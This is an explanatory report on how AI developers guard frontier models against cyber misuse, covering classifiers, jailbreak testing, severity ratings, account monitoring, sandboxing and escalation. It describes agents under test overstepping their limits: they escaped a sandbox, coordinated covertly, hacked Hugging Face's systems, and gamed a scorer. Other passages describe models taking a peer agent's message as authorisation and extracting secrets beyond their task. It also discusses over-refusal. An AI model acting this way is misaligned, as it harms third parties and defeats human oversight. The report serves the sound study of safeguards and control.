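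The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, also had two stages. SC Media reports that the first screened the model's internal activity and the second used a classifier. Anthropic trained its classifiers partly on attacks written by automated testers. When the classifiers blocked a request, the system sent it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the customer still got an answer.

Several layers of safeguards are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Two layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated, but one in ten if they missed the same requests. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to reduce this overlap.

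### Where Anthropic draws the line

No one can test whether a classifier works without first defining harm. After Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July, Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers used.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security tools, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
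| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, incident response, malware analysis | Allow, although some requests are blocked by mistake |

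Anthropic deliberately blocks part of the low-risk category and calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers are less likely to miss a dangerous one. The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary can obtain only help that is unlikely to be dangerous.

The line between the two dual-use categories depends partly on what other models can do, so it will move whenever a rival releases a better model. This makes sense if the aim is to deny attackers capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. But the line is hard to apply, because a classifier may have to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find before anyone knows whether it exists.

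### When an account looks risky

A user whose request is blocked can try again, so OpenAI also assesses accounts, using signals such as repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for flaws on a large scale. An account that reaches a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer.

When harmful requests are rare, most of a safeguard's flags can be false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a safeguard catches 95% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. Banning every customer after a single flag would mostly punish innocent people, and sending every flag to a person would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

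OpenAI can monitor a risky account more closely, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or remove the account's access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It can also switch Astra to a stricter setting, in which the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept. For high-risk users, the monitors also use more context to detect abuse that no single message reveals. In the most worrying cases, OpenAI suspends or bans the account.

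When a business builds a product on Astra, thousands of people may use the model through that business's account. OpenAI lets the business attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person who misuses the product without affecting the others. The identifier is optional, and without it OpenAI may have to choose between tolerating an abuser and restricting the whole business.

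OpenAI admits that acting against accounts is "a coarse tool" and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. Its main remedy is trusted access, which helps professionals who pass the checks. A wrongly flagged student or hobbyist would need a way to get their account restored, but OpenAI's published list of responses does not include one.

### Coverage

A coverage test measures whether a safeguard detects the kinds of request it should stop, before anyone tries to fool it. OpenAI built its test for Astra's misuse monitors from three sources: borderline or risky cases from real use, conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and invented examples of behaviour that had not yet appeared in real use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. OpenAI found that Astra's safety reasoner performed about as well as GPT-5.5's. Similar performance may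 still leave more risk, because Astra is far more capable than GPT-5.5 and each harmful answer that gets through could be more useful to an attacker.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran a coverage test on Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of harmful requests that got an answer fell by about half. But Astra also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1% for Sol. SecureBio noted in its earlier test of Sol that answers vary greatly in how risky they are, so some missed refusals are more serious than others.

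Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses coverage and resistance to jailbreaks separately, both for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. It also considers the severity of a jailbreak along with the robustness of the safeguards. Separating coverage from resistance is useful because they need different fixes. A classifier that was never trained on a certain kind of request needs new examples, whereas one that recognises the plain request but misses the disguised version needs training against attacks.

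### Robustness to jailbreaks

OpenAI's best-known figure for Astra comes from a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. It then gave the same prompts to several models without the surrounding classifiers and counted the refusals. The table shows the results for cybersecurity and for the most severe biological requests. The confidence interval shows the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts.

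| Model | Cyber prompts refused | 95% confidence interval | Severe biology prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% | 73.0% |

The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is much too large to be chance, but it probably exaggerates the improvement, because the attackers practised on older models and aimed their prompts at those models' weaknesses. The test also leaves out most of the safeguards customers encounter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls that family's safeguards the company's most robust up to then. That claim concerned the whole system, so the bare model's 59% refusal rate doesn't contradict it.

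A model can also do well on such a test by memorising the style of the attacks it trained on. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate covers both halves, so it must have refused at least 83% of the prompts from the unfamiliar attacker, even if it refused all the others. That is well above GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score and is good evidence that the training carries over to new attacks, at least those from another automated system.

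About one in twelve cyber prompts still got past Astra's refusals. Cybersecurity was Astra's weakest category in this test, which also included two levels each of biology and violence prompts.

Other developers use similar tests, but the details differ too much for reliable comparison. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes jailbreak templates, each used in a single message, and measures whether they make the model answer requests it would otherwise have refused, which isolates the effect of the jailbreak. xAI reports that Grok refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. But a single message gives an attacker no chance to react to a refusal, so the result is weak evidence of how Grok would respond to a persistent attacker.

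### Surviving every attempt

In OpenAI's second test, an automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and adjusts its approach based on the model's answers. The grader checks whether an answer could meaningfully help with the harmful request, so a reply that sounds compliant but contains nothing useful does not count against the model.

The attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if all of them fail. This standard is much harder to meet than an average refusal rate, but it is closer to the attacker's point of view, since one success may be enough. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the model's chance of passing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that refuses 99% of the time would probably fail at least once in 100 attempts, since its chance of passing is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance of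 passing, it would need a failure rate of about 0.1% per attempt.

Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence can help either the attacker or the developer. Many attempts are variations on one idea, so if the first fails, the rest probably will too. In an extreme case, one attacker in a hundred has a method that always works and the other 99 have methods that never do. The safeguards still fail 1% of the time on average, but 99 of the 100 attackers will fail however often they try. But an attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed with each attempt. In a real service, repeated attempts also draw attention to the account, and the developer may restrict it before the hundredth. The 37% therefore illustrates how quickly small risks add up and is not a forecast for any actual model.

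Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, where the attackers were quite different from those used in its training. The smaller GPT-6 Luna improved too, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would resist every attack, so a robustness score means little unless the developer also measures how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

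### Old jailbreaks and new ones

Fixing a jailbreak in one model does not guarantee that the next model will resist it. In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. Attackers with little skill got past the model's built-in safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts across cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

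A regression test is meant to catch this by retrying old jailbreaks on each new model. OpenAI tested Astra together with its surrounding safeguards to see whether a jailbroken Astra could still write exploits on ExploitBench, where it gets a perfect score with approved defenders' access. Neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks led to a successful exploit. This result is more meaningful than a refusal rate because it measures what an attacker would obtain. But ExploitBench covers only flaws in one component of Chrome, so a jailbreak that helped with another part of an attack could go unnoticed.

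Regression tests cover only known jailbreaks, so OpenAI also ran automated searches for new ones. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, counting only the computing used to run the model under attack. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing those protections when it released Astra.

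Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's searchers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so they should find weaknesses faster with the same resources. Their success still suggests that other weaknesses remain, and outsiders may be more numerous and have much more time. OpenAI considers it likely that any model of this kind will have some universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. It aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

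Four outside companies attacked Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI counted a jailbreak as serious only if it met a similar standard. Testers first showed how many kinds of forbidden help the jailbreak unlocked. They then measured how much skill the model lost while jailbroken, starting with a small part of ExploitBench and moving to the full test, because a clumsy jailbreak can make a model comply with requests but carry them out badly. None of the companies met the standard, though Astra may still have given some forbidden answers.

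### The Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic learned about one weakness in Fable 5 only after release. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. The US government learned of their report and imposed the export controls of 12 June, three days after the launch. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

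Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same work without the bypass. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless. These comparisons are strong evidence that the reported bypass exposed no unique ability. They cannot show what a more skilled user might have obtained with the same method, though Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by then.

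It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure comes from retesting one known technique, so it can't be compared with Astra's 91.5% on a varied set of attacks. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

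Anthropic's September report on Fable 5.1 offers the closest comparison with Astra's outside tests. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Like OpenAI's finding, this does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and the two companies may use different severity thresholds.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

People disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got Fable 5 to provide information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and published screenshots. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. Screenshots can't settle the disagreement without an agreed measure of how much the answers would help an attacker.

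Anthropic has drafted such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is only informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each step is supposed to be several times more serious than the last. The rating combines scores for four properties:

| Property | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives attackers much more than existing tools, and helps experts as well as beginners |
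| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the jailbreak into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

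Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then, before other tools could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. The rule stops developers from treating harmless answers as emergencies. It would probably also have put the Amazon finding near the bottom of the scale. This is a reason for caution, because Anthropic drafted the scale after the government had reacted to that finding much more strongly than the company thought justified.

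The rule has another weakness when many developers apply it. Each can dismiss a jailbreak of its own model by citing the others' models as existing tools. If they all do so, the help available to attackers can keep growing even though no single jailbreak is rated high. Checking the baseline against what attackers actually use would reduce this problem.

A common scale could still help companies decide what to fix first and help governments judge how worried to be. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating and says its response programme operates around the clock. Anthropic plans to begin deploying protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It has also opened a reporting scheme through HackerOne, a service that connects security researchers with companies, where people can submit cyber jailbreaks they find for review.

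### False alarms

The safeguards on Fable 5.1 measurably lower its performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Anthropic published scores for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes computer tasks through typed commands. Fable scored 5.1 points lower, which paddo attributes to its cyber safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. A difference in training cannot explain the gap, because Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

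Customers may not realise that a safeguard caused such a loss. After Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought the model itself had become worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm found that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said it would notify users when this happened. The fallback model also needs its own testing, because paddo reports that every successful break in Anthropic's attack evaluations of Fable 5.1 ran on it.

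The increase in false alarms was partly deliberate. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it built after the Amazon report would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By September it had reduced these false alarms, and Fable 5.1 produced fewer than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyber work.

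OpenAI accepted a similar tradeoff with Astra. Before the release, it warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt long tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused or otherwise safely answered 99.8% of severe requests, up from 94.3%.

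Some blocks on legitimate work are deliberate rather than classifier errors. With standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of OpenAI's tasks that asked for an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92% for approved users of Daybreak Blue. An honest tester without approval may see the refusals as false alarms, but OpenAI intended them. Developers should therefore report deliberate blocks on legitimate work separately from mistaken ones, since better classifiers can reduce only the mistaken ones.

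Users can report a safeguard's mistake only if they know the safeguard was applied. Fable 5 at first had hidden limits on requests related to developing advanced AI models. Hidden limits may be harder for an attacker to study, but they also prevent an honest researcher from telling a restriction from a bad answer. After criticism from researchers, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

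### Attacks divided among accounts

Nearly all of these tests examine a single request, a single conversation or a known jailbreak, but a patient attacker may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI recognises that someone can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful operation, spread over different sessions, accounts, products and tools. Each conversation might look like ordinary debugging or a routine question about a known flaw. Even a classifier that made no errors would allow all of them, because none breaks a rule.

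A developer has to connect the parts of an operation to notice the whole. OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context from more than one conversation, and it assesses cyber risk across whole campaigns. But it describes the wider monitoring mainly as a measure for users it already considers high-risk, so the monitoring may never cover an attacker whose accounts each stay below that level. Identity checks could make it harder to run many accounts, but ordinary customers don't undergo the checks that Daybreak requires.

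If the attacker also uses another company's model, neither company has a full record of the attacker's activity. A shared severity scale would help the companies compare jailbreak techniques, but they could not use it to link two harmless-looking accounts to the same person. Sharing customer information could let them do so, but it would considerably reduce customers' privacy.

The published refusal rates therefore don't measure how often a divided attack would succeed. In a more direct test, an authorised team would carry out a harmless imitation of such an attack through ordinary accounts, without warning the reviewers. The test would measure how much of the work the team finished before anyone connected the accounts, and how many innocent customers the reviewers restricted while looking for the team.

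## Monitoring models for unauthorised actions, and escalating alerts

Misuse classifiers and account checks are meant to identify customers who want to do harm, so they are of little use when a model starts an attack that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. To prevent such unauthorised actions, developers isolate the environments where they test models, monitor what the models do there, and decide in advance who must stop a model when an alert comes in.

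### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym at the time. Its technical report attributes most of the attack to a research model that it never intended to release. This model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard tasks and to work with other agents. Sol played a smaller role in the attack.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. The agents also lacked two protections that customers' agents can have: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that they did not run on these tests.

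The main remaining protection was the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's programs away from the internet and OpenAI's other systems. But the agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could connect to the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in the server and got online through it. They also used it as a message board, although OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone.

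Many of the agents were stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks that ExploitGym then contained, and some of these may be impossible. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were from this group. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI had given them more time to reason.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might have material that would help them pass. They found login credentials publicly visible online and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production machines, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of computers and downloaded four private code repositories.

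Many of them already had the hidden text that counts as a solution, but carried on because they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One hesitated because its task did not cover Hugging Face's systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, though the other agent had no authority to give it. Others refused to take part. Agents in much the same situation made different choices, which is a reason to distrust a safety test with only a few runs.

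### Warnings before the discovery

OpenAI had been getting warnings since May. It linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. By then, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
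|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The package server had failed, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the server, removed shared credentials and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
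| 17 July | Staff learned of Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of the package server's credentials | Staff stopped ExploitGym and made the connection the next day |

The alert of 27 June is the most troubling because the detection worked but the test continued. Responders had correctly identified the test behind the activity and found the message board. On 5 July OpenAI fixed the flaw that agents had used to take control of the server. It then restarted cyber tests with agents that still had reasons to cheat, and by 8 July agents were online again.

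OpenAI could also have noticed the behaviour during training. When it re-examined the records after the incident, it found that one training run behind the main attacker had produced more and more attempts to probe the surrounding systems. Training had sometimes rewarded these attempts because they helped the model finish its task. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors before this search, so the earlier monitors might not have found the pattern.

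### The outside review

OpenAI let two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

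METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' main motive.

The reviewers could say much less about OpenAI's own conduct. The company limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that shorter period for the whole review. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation, its planned fixes or the earlier incidents in training. It therefore helps explain why the agents attacked, but not why staff let the tests continue in June.

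METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, but METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The volume of material was a more serious limitation, because the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

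The Decoder reports that METR has urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. To find the causes of this one, investigators would also need the staff's messages and decisions from May and June.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other developers had similar failures. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos had escaped a sandbox during a safety test and gained internet access to email a researcher about its task.

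Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told the environment was a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide any of this, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

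Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

Limits on customers could not have prevented any of these incidents, because no customer was using the models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was available only to a small number of OpenAI employees, which is stricter than any restricted-access programme. Developers also need test results before they can decide which customers should get a model. If they reduce the safeguards during testing to measure its full ability, the riskiest period may end before any customer applies for access.

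### Isolating the tests

OpenAI's sandboxes failed because they depended on a less secure service. Blocking an agent's direct internet connection achieves little if the agent can take over a nearby server that has one. OpenAI has since removed the package server from these research environments and now requires high-risk programs to run inside virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Two independent sets of network controls limit what each program can reach, so an agent that gets past one is still restricted by the other.

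High-risk tests are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service. Some can use a service that stores copies of web pages. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra stays offline and does not let agents install packages during the test. This is safer, but the test may underestimate what a model could do for a real attacker, who can download tools.

Separate runs also need to be isolated from one another, because ending a run is not enough if later agents can find its files. On 19 July, agents using another unreleased model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used these to regain administrator access, then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's research infrastructure. The model belonged to the same family as Astra, although OpenAI says Astra itself was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

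OpenAI is adding decoys that raise an alert when an agent accesses them, and is using its own models to look for weaknesses in the isolation. Regular testing matters because later network changes can make a boundary insecure even if it was secure when it was built.

### From alert to pause

OpenAI's new escalation chain begins with automatic monitors that examine a model's written reasoning, its actions and the order in which it takes them. They look for signs of behaviour such as cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security controls. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

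According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the monitors work in layers. The first layer is meant to catch as many problems as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A later layer assigns priorities, which determine how urgently staff hear about a problem. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour.

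The safety, security and research staff who receive a page can end the experiment immediately. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

On 27 June a responder could let the test continue without showing that it was safe. The new rule reverses this burden of proof, which is probably its most valuable feature. But it applies only to the most severe alerts, so it would have helped in June only if the monitors had put the scanning in that category. OpenAI is still working out which behaviour belongs at each severity level and who may approve a restart.

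If the notification and the staff's check each take the full 30 minutes, an agent can continue for an hour after the monitors detect it. A one-hour response would have been fast enough to limit much of the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters. It might have been too slow to protect the company's credentials, because on 11 July agents shared live credentials on the message board 29 minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious file.

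OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents before the incident gives some idea of how much work it takes to review alerts. SecurityBrief reported in March that the system had examined tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. That is about seven a day, which a small team of human reviewers could handle. The system had also flagged every conversation that employees reported separately, but this does not show how much misbehaviour both the system and the employees missed.

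The wider monitoring could produce far more alerts, since OpenAI now applies it to tests that give models difficult security tasks. OpenAI says it also needs "significantly more compute resources". Newer models may also be harder to monitor, because Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Monitoring customers' agents

The monitor that can halt a customer's task in Astra works similarly. It compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for, and looks for actions such as moving sensitive data without permission or deleting something the user wanted to keep. It can pause the task without first paging OpenAI's staff, and it keeps monitoring if the user reviews the pause and lets the agent continue.

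Asking the user makes sense when it is unclear what the user wanted. It works less well when the agent is about to damage someone else's system, because the user can't give permission on the owner's behalf. A user in a hurry may also approve an action without reading the explanation. Businesses can have alerts sent to their own security teams, who may be better able to investigate.

The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so harm can happen before it intervenes. Its coverage depends on how customers connect to Astra. It does not cover the Chat Completions interface, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. Some requests through another interface arrive without a record linking them to earlier steps. The monitor can still raise an alert about these requests, but it can't follow the whole task or pause it. A business that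 relies on automatic pauses therefore has to check that its software uses a connection that supports them.

### Whether existing safeguards would have prevented the incident

In its September announcement about Astra, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards its customers had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It based this on tests it ran afterwards.

OpenAI found that its production classifiers would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is good evidence that the classifiers would have interrupted the agents, but interrupting them would have defeated the purpose of the test. OpenAI has to disable the classifiers for the most dangerous tests, so it can't rely on them as a safeguard.

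The standing instructions and software that customers' agents use are more promising, because they can guide a model without blocking every exploit. In preliminary experiments, they cut the rate at which agents attacked surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. If 700 agents had joined the attack without these protections, the same reduction would have left about seven. The number might have been zero, since the agents depended on one another's discoveries. But a few could still have caused trouble, since a single agent started the main message board.

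OpenAI also ran auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. However, a live agent could have responded to a refusal by trying something else. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an auto-review refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command.

OpenAI also says that the reasoning monitors it had in August, after it had studied the incident, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim does not cover the monitors it had in July. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

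OpenAI is probably right that a customer's agent with every safeguard running would have been much less likely to attack Hugging Face. The evidence that the safeguards would have prevented the incident is weaker, because OpenAI designed and ran the checks after it knew what to look for. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

### Trap tasks and other tests of Astra

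After the incident, OpenAI built the decoy test in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Each task in the test places a second piece of hidden text in a system next to the real target. Reaching that text takes about as much skill as solving an easier ExploitGym problem. A well-behaved model should leave that system alone, even if it repeatedly fails at its own task.

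When OpenAI ran a slightly revised version later in September, Sol attacked in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53%. Astra again never attacked, and solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately. The two smaller GPT-6 models also never attacked.

The system card reports several related tests, all without the full set of safeguards that customers have.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
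|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an auto-review refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or blocked access | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board for agents | 52% | 0% |

Astra's result on the trap tasks is unlikely to come from practice on the same kind of trap. OpenAI did not include such traps in Astra's training, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It created the auto-review and warning tests only after that training had ended. The improvement therefore seems to carry over at least partly to new situations.

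According to OpenAI's notes of 9 September, the trap tasks involve only two planted services and unusually difficult security problems, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work. A score of zero also does not rule out rare failures. A model that behaves well in 300 independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%, which would matter for a developer that launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in July.

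Astra's 19% on the warning test, which mostly covers low-stakes situations, shows that it does not respect every boundary. OpenAI found more serious examples when it replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's. However, Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which is how the agents got into Hugging Face. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a safeguard that blocked the release of unreviewed code.

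In AISI's simulated exercises, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, which is the strongest reason not to generalise from the trap tasks. Some of these actions were supply-chain attacks, which target software that other programs depend on. Astra wrote malicious code for simulated open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. When the instructions were more explicit, malicious actions occurred in only 2 of 500 runs. This suggests that clear limits are an easy and effective safeguard, but they do not replace isolation.

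The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, but AISI could not yet tell whether that was true. AISI noted that in real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

Astra often asked the user for permission before taking certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases its reasoning showed that it knew no person had replied. Developers could prevent this by having the surrounding software block the action until an authorised person approves it, so the model does not decide what counts as permission.

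## Models that speed up AI research

A model has AI self-improvement capability if it can do or speed up the research that produces better AI models. Many of the agents that AI companies monitor are helping to build those companies' next models. Restricting customer access does little to limit the use of this capability, because the developer is its main user.

### From research help to recursive self-improvement

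At the lowest level, a person chooses the research problem and the model helps with tasks such as writing code, running experiments or working out why a training run crashed. Models already do much of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number.

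At a higher level, a model measurably speeds up the whole research process, so that better models arrive sooner. Faster coding may contribute little to this. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic encountered this limit when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it.

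At the highest level, called full recursive self-improvement, a model designs and trains its successor unaided, and the successor can do the same. Some researchers hope that such systems would find better ways to make AI follow human intentions, according to Fortune (2026), but many safety experts fear that other abilities would improve faster. Anthropic wrote in June that AI had not reached this level and might never reach it.

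Current models are weakest at deciding what to work on. Anthropic examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions and preferred Mythos Preview's to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Five months earlier, the best model had scored 51%. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models' judgement is improving, but the test does not show that it matches a good researcher's.

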